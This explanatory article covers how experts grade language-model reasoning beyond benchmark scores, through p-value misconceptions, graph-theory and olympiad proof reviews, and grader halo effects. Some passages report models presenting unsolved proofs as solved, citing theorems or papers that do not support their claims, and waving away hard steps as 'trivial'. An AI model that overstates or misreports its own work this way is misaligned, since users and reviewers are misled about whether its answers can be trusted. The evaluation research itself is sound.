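# Expert Review of Language-Model Reasoning: Conceptual Accuracy and the Recognition of Fallacies

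## What expert review is and what a benchmark score leaves out

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing and then usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is why a chatbot answers a question instead of adding more questions to it. People now bring these models problems they would once have taken to a statistician or a lawyer. Researchers check the answers in two main ways. They can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with stored answers, and report the share that the model gets right. They can also use expert review, in which people with professional or research competence in the subject read and grade what the model wrote.

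Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, did both. They work at a statistics institute in Taiwan and wanted a model that was good at statistics but small enough to run on modest hardware. They started with LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on statistical material in several rounds. For the benchmark, they collected 678 practice questions for AP Statistics, an American high-school exam that can earn college credit, and kept the 287 that worked as plain text. Each question had five options. The starting model answered 108 questions correctly (37.63%), and the finished model, StatLLaMA, answered 119 (41.46%). Random guessing would get about 57 right. Zeng and Huang also compared about twenty training variants on these same questions before choosing the final one, so part of the gain may come from picking a variant that happened to score well.

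To get these percentages, Zeng and Huang prompted the model to output only the letter of its choice, which left it no room to explain its answer. A script then extracted the letter and compared it with the key. This is exact-match scoring, in which an answer earns credit only if it is identical to the stored one. It also works for numbers and short phrases. Other evaluators let the model write an explanation but leave it out of the score.

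### What the letter records

Evaluators accept this because machines have trouble grading open answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the difficulty in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question Q has a set A_Q of correct answers, and grading a response R means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q. If the set has a single member, such as the year of a battle, comparing strings is enough, and in mathematics a program can often establish that two expressions are equal. But a sound explanation of a clinical trial can be worded in too many ways to list. Multiple choice avoids the problem by showing the model one correct answer alongside some wrong ones and asking it to pick.

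Choosing the right answer from a list tends to be easier than writing it. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark covering many academic subjects, without showing it the questions. It was right 41% of the time, where chance is 10%. This measures how much the options alone reveal about the answer. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question doesn't have to rely on such clues, so the result is little evidence of how any particular model reached its score. For a more direct comparison, they gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. Its accuracy was much higher on multiple choice, and 85% of the grading errors in that format were cases where the model got credit even though its free-response answer was wrong.

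Two models with the same score can also differ in what they did with the questions they missed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams to 15 models from four companies. Scores ranged from 55% to 78%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano each got 49 questions right, or 67.1%. Of the 24 questions GPT-5 missed, it gave a wrong answer to 7, ended without a definite conclusion on 14, and returned a blank response to 3. GPT-5.4-nano gave 19 wrong answers. Anyone taking statistical advice from one of these models would want to know how often it gives a wrong answer rather than no definite answer, which the score doesn't show.

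Leaving out a conclusion was sometimes the best response available. One of the exams contained questions that depended on the result of an earlier question, which the models never saw, and a model that correctly declined to answer them earned zero. Two of the 25 answers in that exam's key were also wrong. McGee and colleagues found the errors by rechecking every question that no model, or only one, had answered "correctly". Until they fixed the key, a model that got those two questions right would have lost marks.

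### A p-value of 0.03

Suppose researchers test a drug for high blood pressure by giving it to half of their patients and a dummy pill to the other half. After three months, the average pressure in the drug group is 5 units lower. Because patients vary, the averages would differ somewhat even if both groups had taken the dummy pill. The null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference to the average outcome, and the statistician asks how unusual a gap of 5 units would be if that were true. She divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance from one trial to the next. With a standard error of 2.3, the result is about 2.17. If the null hypothesis were true, a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.03.

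Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the p-value is the probability of a test result at least as large as the observed one if *every* assumption behind the calculation is correct, including the null hypothesis, a condition that textbook definitions tend to omit. A small p-value in a drug trial may therefore mean that the drug has an effect, but it may also mean that the trial's staff broke the protocol, or that the researchers ran a dozen analyses and published the one with the smallest p-value.

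Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a cut-off they fixed in advance, usually 0.05. With that cut-off, the result is described as "significant at the 5% level". A statistically significant result is not necessarily important, because even a trivial effect can meet the cut-off in a large enough trial.

To find the 95% confidence interval, the statistician repeats the test for every possible effect of the drug, not just zero, and keeps the effect sizes whose p-value is above 0.05. In this trial, they range from roughly 0.5 to 9.5 units. Zero lies just outside this range because its p-value is 0.03. About 95% of intervals computed this way in valid studies contain the true effect, but that does not mean this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

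In a made-up example, someone asks a model, "A trial of a drug reports p = 0.03. What does this show?" The model replies, "The result is significant at the 5% level. There is only a 3% probability that the drug has no effect, so it works."

The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. This mistake is very common. Greenland and colleagues list it first among 25 misinterpretations and note that many scientists with statistical training fall back into it. The American Statistical Association ruled it out in a formal statement, whose six principles appear in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

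If the question were multiple choice and the correct option were "the result is statistically significant at the 5% level", a model with this mistaken view could still score full marks. But a patient who read the model's written answer would get a false idea of the odds that the drug is useless.

A better question would include the 3% misreading among the wrong options. Test designers write questions to probe understanding, and the Comprehensive Assessment of Outcomes in Statistics, one of the exams that McGee and colleagues used, exists for that purpose. But the designer has to foresee the error. A model may also well reject a misreading when it is listed next to the right answer, then produce it when the question has no answer options.

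### Reading the whole answer

A statistician reviewing the drug answer reads both sentences. Her criteria depend on the study, but Zeng and Huang's list covers most of them. Conceptual accuracy means that the ideas an answer states or relies on are correct, whether or not its final answer is. Logical coherence means that each step follows from the earlier ones and no steps contradict each other. The list also includes clarity of explanation, proper use of technical terms, and the ability to recognise or avoid statistical fallacies. Recognising and avoiding fallacies are separate abilities, because a model may identify a reasoning error in a statement it is shown and still make the same error in its own answer when a question invites it. The drug answer is clear and uses "significant" correctly, so a reviewer who judged only clarity and terminology would pass it.

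Zeng and Huang had researchers with statistical training read answers from StatLLaMA and from its starting model. The prompts were conceptual questions, questions about a supplied set of statistical facts, and requests for advice like those an applied statistician gets. Zeng and Huang report that StatLLaMA did notably better, with more structured explanations, closer adherence to the supplied facts, and advice that matched accepted practice.

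It is hard to know how much to rely on this, because Zeng and Huang do not report how many reviewers there were, what scale they used, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written which answer. The paper prints three pairs of answers, which allow a partial check. None of them deals with misread p-values or confidence intervals, although the review was meant to probe both.

In one of the printed cases, a medical intern has blood-pressure readings from the same patients at several times of day and asks whether to use repeated-measures ANOVA, a test for comparing averages when each person is measured more than once. Both models' answers are yes. Zeng and Huang credit StatLLaMA with also suggesting a more flexible class of models and raising the assumption of sphericity. StatLLaMA did suggest the other models, but its printed answer does not contain the word "sphericity".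 The answer requires equal variances across the time slots, whereas sphericity is a related but different condition about the variances of the *differences* between time slots.

Another pair concerns the assumptions of linear regression, a method for predicting one quantity from others. The prompt supplied four assumptions and the starting model listed seven. Zeng and Huang fault the model for the extra material but don't mention its false claim that the predictors must be uncorrelated with one another. Regression tolerates correlated predictors, as long as none is an exact combination of the rest. The review still has some value, and StatLLaMA's answers may well be better. But nobody outside the project can reproduce the judgment "notably improved", whereas anyone with the model and the 287 questions can recompute the 41.46%.

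Researchers can make a review easier to check by having graders mark each answer against a rubric, a set of criteria that often carry points. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had several human judges mark answers to 50 statistics questions from 0 to 5, with separate marks for the correctness of the final answer (40% of the total), the step-by-step explanation (35%) and the reasoning (25%). Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, before any extra training, averaged 2.5 for correctness but 3.6 for explanation and 3.5 for reasoning. A benchmark score would have included only correctness. Perhaps the model often chose a sensible method and then made arithmetic mistakes, in which case the higher marks are useful to a teacher. Or perhaps the judges were generous to text that read well. They agreed less on explanation and reasoning than on correctness, so generous marking remains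 a possible explanation.

Experts have little time to spare, and Chandak and colleagues call expert grading too slow and costly for the volume of testing now done. Many evaluators therefore use an automatic grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, usually with a rubric or a reference answer. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI systems, says that these marks need checking against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks are in common use and may be especially useful where time, expertise or resources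 are short, but that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

McGee and colleagues' study shows how ease of automation can shape an evaluation. Their exams had 73 multiple-choice questions and 17 that called for a written answer, including half of the doctoral-level exam. The written answers needed a human grader with a rubric, so the team left them for a later study. In the meantime, they applied topic modelling, which sorts texts by which words tend to occur together, to all 1,350 explanations the models had written. The 15 models drew on much the same statistical concepts, whatever their scores. But topic modelling can miss conceptual errors, because an explanation that wrongly says a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis uses nearly the same words as one that correctly says it is not.

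## Conceptual accuracy and the correct final answer

Conceptual accuracy concerns ideas such as what a term means, what a theorem states and when it applies, what a quantity measures, and which method suits a problem. The model that interpreted p = 0.03 as "a 3% probability that the drug has no effect" made a conceptual error, rather than a factual or arithmetic one, because it misdescribed what a p-value is. An idea counts even when the answer relies on it without stating it. For example, a model that subtracts 0.03 from 1 and reports a 97% chance that the drug works is relying on the same misreading.

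An answer can be conceptually accurate but contain factual errors, as when a model explains p-values correctly but describes a trial of 200 patients as a trial of 2,000. It can also be conceptually accurate but incomplete. Someone who asks what p = 0.03 shows probably wants to know how much the drug lowers blood pressure, and a reply can omit this without making a conceptual error. The final answer is the part that a benchmark compares with its answer key.

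### Where the 3% goes wrong

Imagine companies test 1,000 new drugs, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. Each trial has 80% power, which means a drug that works has an 80% chance of giving a significant result. The cut-off for significance is 0.05, so a useless drug has a 5% chance of giving one anyway.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
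| Drug does nothing | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45, or 36%, come from useless drugs. The 5% is a share of the 900 useless drugs, while the 36% is a share of the 125 drugs with significant results. A doctor reading a trial report knows that the result is significant and wants to know whether the drug works, so she needs the second kind of figure. She can't get it from the p-value, because that figure depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, working drugs would produce 400 significant results and useless ones 25, so only about 6% of the significant results would be false.

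The 36% chance of being useless applies to drugs with any p-value up to 0.05, not to a drug with a p-value of exactly 0.03. Working drugs often produce much smaller p-values. If the 100 working drugs are all equally effective, about 31 of them will have p-values below 0.001, compared with about one of the 900 useless drugs. A drug with a p-value near 0.03 is more likely to be useless. About 9 useless drugs (1% of 900) will fall between 0.025 and 0.035, but only about 4 working ones, so roughly two thirds of the drugs in that range do nothing. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, about 19% of the drugs in that range would be useless. The model's 3% would be correct only if about 88% of the drugs worked, and the question gave no reason to think so.

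### Right answers and sound reasons

Seven people are at a party. Can each of them shake hands with exactly three of the others? They can't, but a model can get the answer right or wrong, and can argue well or badly, in any combination. These four replies are invented:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "No. Three handshakes each makes 21, but every handshake involves two people, so the total must be even." | "No. Seven is a prime number, so the handshakes can't come out equal." |
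| Wrong answer | "The total would be 21, but it must be even, so this is impossible. Answer: yes." | "Yes. Everyone has six people to choose from, and three is fewer than six." |

A benchmark gives full credit to the reply about prime numbers and none to the one that ends with a slip of the pen.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines how these combinations occur in physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, writing each solution in numbered steps. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions and marked the earliest step that made a false claim. Two language models separately debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The labels describe the written text, which may not reflect how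 the model arrived at its answer.

By these labels, 130 solutions had the right answer and no error, 83 had the wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step. Only two of the errors in those 24 solutions undermined the argument for the answer. Eight others were in an approach that the model dropped or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were arithmetic or algebra mistakes that did not affect the conclusion.

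One of those two solutions concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked, among other things, whether the last quantity in a list, a resonance frequency, moved up or down. It moves down because the mute adds mass. The model answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude*, a different item on the list, decreases. The other question asked how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model argued that every value above zero occurs exactly twice. The two values it treated as equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

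All 83 solutions with a wrong answer also contained an error, which is nearly true by definition because a wrong answer is itself a false claim about the problem. Yeadon and colleagues had also cleaned up the questions first. Of the 99 they examined closely, 16 had a stored answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They discarded another question, about metal fatigue, because its key assumed a limit of ten million load cycles when one million is an equally standard choice. As with the faulty statistics key, a model could reason soundly and still be marked wrong.

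A model can also deduce the correct answer and then report a wrong one. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe an olympiad problem whose answer is "all even numbers". The model QwQ correctly deduced this, but gave only the number 2 as its boxed final answer. They attribute this error to training methods that reward a model for a boxed answer. QwQ's reasoning was not a proof, and the judges gave it no points on that problem, but the reasoning was better than the boxed answer. In the same competition, OpenAI's o3-mini got both the reasoning and the final answer wrong on a problem about a two-player game. It argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.

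### Eleven proofs in graph theory

When a problem asks for a proof, the conclusion is usually part of the question, so repeating it earns no credit and the grader has to judge the argument. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on graph theory, the study of points joined by lines, such as people at a party joined by handshakes. Of its 63 problems, 31 cover definitions and basic properties, 21 cover algorithms and the structure of graphs, and 11 require graduate-level proofs. The proof problems come from a standard textbook, Diestel's *Graph Theory*, and a graph theorist at Louisiana State University provided the reference solutions.

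Five models attempted each problem twice, once with the bare question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three evaluators with long experience of grading graduate mathematics then read every attempt at the 11 proofs. They saw the problem, the model's proof and the reference solution, but not which model had written the proof or which prompt it had received. Each evaluator gave 0 for a completely wrong proof, 0.5 for a partially correct one, or 1 for one that was correct and complete, and added a one-sentence justification. The evaluators then turned their own scores into verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". With the bare question, the average results were:

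| Model | Release | Proofs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | June 2025 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Claude rose to 18% and Llama to 3%, while Gemini fell to 18% and Mistral to 9%.

With only 11 proofs, each one counts for about nine percentage points, and GPT-5's score amounts to about nine successes. Even if the 11 are a fair sample of graduate exercises, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 98%. One success, roughly Claude's result, is compatible with any rate up to about 41%. So GPT-5 was clearly ahead, but the order of the other four means little. Gemini led Mistral by about three of the 33 verdicts that each model received, a gap that could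 come from a single proof on which all three evaluators agreed.

The models may also have seen some of these exercises in training, since the textbook is widely used. To check for memorised solutions, a graph theorist altered nine GTBench problems and the models tried them again. The outcome stayed the same in 75 of 90 comparisons. But all nine problems came from the easier groups, so the check does not cover the proofs.

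For each proof that fell short, the evaluators also chose one type of failure:

- **Invented definition:** the model makes up or misstates a theorem, lemma or concept.
- **Right method, misapplied:** it picks a suitable method or theorem and then makes an error in using it.
- **Wrong method:** it uses a method that doesn't fit the problem.
- **Incomplete reasoning:** it starts a correct argument and stops before the conclusion.

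Nader and colleagues included refusal as a fifth type, but no model refused.

Models most often failed by misapplying the right method. On one problem, they correctly chose Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing everyone in one group with a different member of another, but made logical errors in using it. All five models failed at least once on a problem about odd cycles (closed routes with an odd number of steps). They generally seemed to understand the approach but did not finish constructing the four cycles that the proof needed. On a problem about even cycles, two evaluators found that Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral had invented or misstated the theorem they relied on.

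An invented definition or a wrong method is plainly a conceptual failure, but incomplete reasoning may not be. GTBench's largest category, "right method, misapplied", is harder to classify because it includes both misunderstandings, such as applying Hall's theorem without checking its condition, and careless mistakes, such as miscounting the edges in a graph. The scores are also coarse. Nader and colleagues point out that a proof that fails only at the final deduction can get the same score as one that fails after the first step.

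A final-answer score can hide whether a model chose the right method. GPT-5 solved only 12 of the 21 intermediate problems with fixed answers (57%), a lower success rate than on the graduate proofs. According to the automatic grader that classified the errors, GPT-5 chose the right method in eight of the nine problems it missed but made mistakes in carrying it out. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that GPT-5 did not know the algorithms.

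Length also made Gemini's proofs harder to evaluate. They averaged almost 4,000 words, compared with 243 for GPT-5's, and the evaluators said they had trouble finding the main argument. Some of Gemini's low score may therefore reflect its writing, since a tired reader can miss a valid step in a proof that long. However, a proof is also not much use to a student if experts can't find its argument.

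### What mathematicians found in full solutions

Before 2025, most mathematics benchmarks for language models checked only the final answer. Petrov and colleagues tested the models' arguments, using the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires full proofs. Four judges, who had all been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection, graded 11 models. Each model tried every problem four times, and two judges marked each attempt out of 7.

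The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, OpenAI's o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2. The top four scores may be too high, because three of those models came out after the problems were public, and the judges graded all four without full anonymity.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were among the best models of the time on questions with short answers. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows both at 85% on a set of high-school competitions. On the olympiad proofs, Gemini earned about 25% of the points and o4-mini about 19%. Part of the gap is due to the olympiad problems being harder, but the judges also saw habits that would help only when nobody reads the argument. Models often worked out a few small cases, noticed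 a pattern and asserted that it always held, which can be a good way to guess a number but doesn't prove anything. O3-mini dismissed essential steps as "trivial", and Gemini cited theorems that the judges could not find.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented the problem as solved. The only exceptions were two attempts by o3. The models' algebra and arithmetic were generally good. Their most common errors were in logic, such as an unjustified leap, and a reader who checked only the calculations would have missed them.

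Epoch AI also read o3-mini's olympiad attempts, but did not take the low scores to mean that the models were far from writing proofs. It thought o3-mini already had much of the raw material for many of the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recalls this judgement and notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later solved one of the hard problems in question. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, two professional mathematicians described Deep Think as a generally helpful research assistant, about as good as the best models then available.

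*Hard2Verify* (2025) showed in more detail where proofs broke down. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking model solutions step by step. Solutions tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a reader who stopped early would have judged them too favorably.

Proof-writing has improved a great deal since then. First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved without publishing the solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems in June 2026, without knowing which system had written which. They classed each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Referees who were unsure whether a gap was minor or major had to consider whether they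 would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without further review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution classed as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

One of those solutions proved that an equation for randomly disturbed heat flow cannot have more than one long-run statistical state. The argument was new, differed from the human one, and impressed the referees. But the referees also saw many solutions that handled routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Non-specialists would have trouble noticing this, because they can follow the routine steps but not the one with the gap.

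In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported how five systems did on ten new problems. The 30 referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models and checks their work, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it uses, solved seven on its own. MerLean, an academic system built on Astra, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which uses the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Between them, the systems solved all ten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these results with the June ones, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

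The new scoring penalised wrong solutions and gave zero for a blank, so leaving a problem blank was better than submitting a wrong solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing on five problems. It also describes a run of another system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. In that run, a language model compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs, so the Ansatz grades are not comparable with the referees' scores.

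Correct proofs were not always well written. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

Mathematicians can now hand part of the checking to a computer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Confirming this requires a person who understands the concepts.

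### Is a right answer enough?

A user might want only the answer and not care how the model reached it. The physics study gives this view some support. Of its 154 right answers, 152 had no error that undermined the argument for them, so reading the reasoning behind a right answer would rarely have changed anything. People trust calculators without seeing the working, and they could reasonably trust a model the same way on a type of question it almost never got wrong.

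But the user doesn't know which answers are right. Yeadon and colleagues could separate the 154 correct answers from the 83 wrong ones, about a third of the total, because they had an answer key, which they had to correct for 14 of their 79 questions. A physicist with a new problem has no key, and the model's reasoning is one of the few things she can check. She could also ask several models and see whether they agree, which is quicker but fails when they share a misconception.

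For some questions, the reasoning is the answer. A student who asks for a proof wants an argument, and a patient who asks what p = 0.03 shows wants an explanation, which he will apply to the next trial he reads about.

A wrong idea can also give the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to a very similar one. In the spectrum problem, the model correctly counted three values below 14 (zero, 11.79 and 11.85). If the limit were 11.8, the correct count would be two, but the model's argument that every value above zero occurs exactly twice allows only odd counts.

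## Logical coherence, clarity and terminology

After checking the ideas in an answer, a reviewer must also judge its logical coherence, clarity and terminology. An answer is logically coherent if its steps follow from one another and don't conflict, even if its starting assumptions are false. It is clear if its intended readers can tell what it claims, and why, without guessing. Its terminology is correct if it uses technical words and symbols with the meanings specialists give them.

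Each of these invented answers about the blood-pressure trial has one main fault:

| Answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "No trial with fewer than 1,000 patients can give a significant result. This one had 200, so its result isn't significant." | The premise is false, but the conclusion follows from it. |
| "The drug lowered average blood pressure by 50 units." | The statement is clear but false. The figure was 5. |
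| "The result is statistically significant, so the drug's effect is large." | The terms are correct, but the step is invalid. |
| "It was below it, so they rejected it." | The writer means that the p-value was below the cut-off and the researchers rejected the null hypothesis, but a reader has to guess. |
| "The p-value runs from 0.5 to 9.5 units, which leaves out zero." | The term is wrong. This is the confidence interval. |

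The model's reply about p = 0.03, that there is "only a 3% probability that the drug has no effect, so it works", is clear and uses the right terms, though a patient might take "significant" to mean "important". Its coherence is harder to judge. Even if the 3% were right, it would follow only that the drug *probably* works. And the 3% follows from the p-value only with the extra premise that a p-value is the probability that the drug has no effect. A reviewer who supplies this premise will accept the step and mark a conceptual error, while one who doesn't will mark an invalid step. A study that counts errors by type needs a rule for such cases, or it will record a disagreement between reviewers who spotted the same mistake.

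Evaluators also use "coherence" to mean different things. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists several definitions. In one, coherence means that the sentences make sense as a whole and connect logically, and in another, that they fit together and sound natural. The invalid argument that a statistically significant effect must be large sounds natural, so a high coherence score in a published study may only mean that the text reads smoothly.

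Graders can confuse these qualities even when each is clearly defined. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds, changing the tasks and the marking scheme each time. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

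### The halo effect

Psychologists call this kind of spillover the halo effect. An overall impression changes someone's judgement of separate attributes, even when there is enough evidence to judge each one independently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. Bertram's *Evaluating students* (2012) quotes Daniel Kahneman on noticing the effect in his own marking. As a young professor, Kahneman read each student's exam essays in a row, and eventually saw that his marks within each booklet were strikingly similar.

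People tend to believe what they can read easily, so fluent writing can produce a halo effect. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) therefore advises evaluators to separate the effects of fluency from those of factual correctness.

A confident tone can do the same. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing the tone of answers from five models of the time. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to write authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well. For others, it told the model to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who are members of the public paid per task, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also checked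 a sample of about 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers where the model refused to respond:

| Hidden instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. They caught about one error in eleven in these answers and more than half in the cautious ones. These fractions are approximate because Hosking and colleagues did not mark the same set of answers as the crowdworkers. They also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter too, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

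Complex vocabulary had much less effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language. Hosking and colleagues also found fewer errors in the complex answers, so the small difference in the crowdworkers' reports may have been justified.

Another part of the study shows a halo effect without any change of tone. The crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that the model had written for a different request. Such a swap can make a summary irrelevant, but it doesn't make the summary less true or consistent. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately where possible.

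Graders' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect their ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American adults to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. The participants read the same comments under different labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 3.35 when labeled as human-written. Ratings of the sound comments barely changed. The human label seems to have made people less alert to bad reasoning, and those who believed a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner.

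### Are specialists immune?

Most of these graders were members of the public, and specialists should be harder to mislead about their own subject. But people who mark writing professionally, or are training to, also show halo effects. In *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland made 6,300 judgements of essays. An essay's content and the quality of its language each affected their marks for its other qualities.

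It is hard to say how large the halo effect is in trained graders, because marks for different qualities can rise together without it. A student who argues well often writes well too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove this overlap by using a statistical model to predict each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion, then subtracting the prediction from the actual mark. If a grader who is unexpectedly generous about an essay's organisation is also unexpectedly generous about its grammar, these differences correlate, which suggests a halo.

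Sunkavalli applied this calculation to trained human raters on two sets of school essays. The human raters' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 when the calculation also included automatic graders, and from 0 to 0.26 when it included only the humans. The results depend so much on the choice of calculation that neither range is a reliable estimate, and figures from different studies are not comparable.

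Expert reviews of AI answers also have trouble separating overlapping qualities. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated one answer from a person and one from a language model. The model's answer got the higher median rating for clinical accuracy (3 against 2), medical terminology (4 against 3) and completeness (5 against 2). It was also longer, at about 290 words compared with 55. With only one pair of answers, we can't tell whether the model's answer was better on all three counts or its thoroughness raised the ratings for accuracy and terminology.

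### Grading one quality at a time

The usual remedy is to stop graders from basing every mark on one impression. A grader can mark all the answers for clarity, then go back and mark them all for coherence. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure* calls this horizontal scoring and recommends it for university applications. In vertical scoring, which is how Kahneman first marked his exams, the grader finishes one application before starting the next.

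Evaluators can also separate two qualities by hiding the information a grader needs to judge one of them. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest between programs that turned structured data into sentences. The graders who rated how natural the sentences sounded did not see the data, so they couldn't mark a sentence down for misstating it. The organisers collected ratings of overall quality separately. Hiding information works well for rating naturalness but is harder to do for accuracy, because a statistician can't check an explanation without reading its prose.

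There is some direct evidence that separate passes help, but it comes from automatic graders. Sunkavalli had six language models mark essays on five qualities, all at once or with a separate request for each. Separate requests cut the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. People might benefit less, because they may well remember their first reading during the second, while a model has no access to its previous marks when each request starts afresh.

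Separate passes also take a long time. If a physicist needs ten minutes to read a solution, marking 50 solutions on four qualities takes over 33 hours instead of about eight, unless later readings go faster. Hiding the author's name takes much less time and prevents the kind of bias that Nahar and colleagues found. The names were hidden from the evaluators of the graph theory proofs in GTBench, although an experienced reader might still recognise a model by its style.

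The order of questions also affects overall scores. Hosking and colleagues compared people who gave only an overall score with people who checked a list of errors first. The second group's overall scores were more closely tied to the errors. Researchers who want accuracy to count towards the overall score should probably ask about accuracy first.

### The same vocabulary, different results

Correct terminology may be of little help to a reviewer deciding which model to trust. McGee and colleagues used topic modelling to find word groupings, or topics, in answers to statistics exams. They tried between 12 and 22 topics, settled on 20, and named them by examining the typical words and reading representative explanations. The topics included hypothesis testing, confidence intervals and reading histograms, and 18 of them came up in more than one exam question.

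The mix of topics was similar across the models and, in a second analysis, across correct and incorrect answers. McGee and colleagues conclude that the models differ much less in which concepts they use than in how reliably they apply them.

Their results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. All the models answered the same questions, which would make their vocabulary similar in any case. Nobody graded the reasoning in the explanations, so McGee and colleagues inferred reliability from the exam scores. Those scores also reflect other abilities, since 24 of the 73 multiple-choice questions required the model to read an image. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest score, 54.8%, but it returned nothing on 15 questions, which McGee and colleagues attribute to technical errors or content filters. It got 40 of the other 58 right, or 69%.

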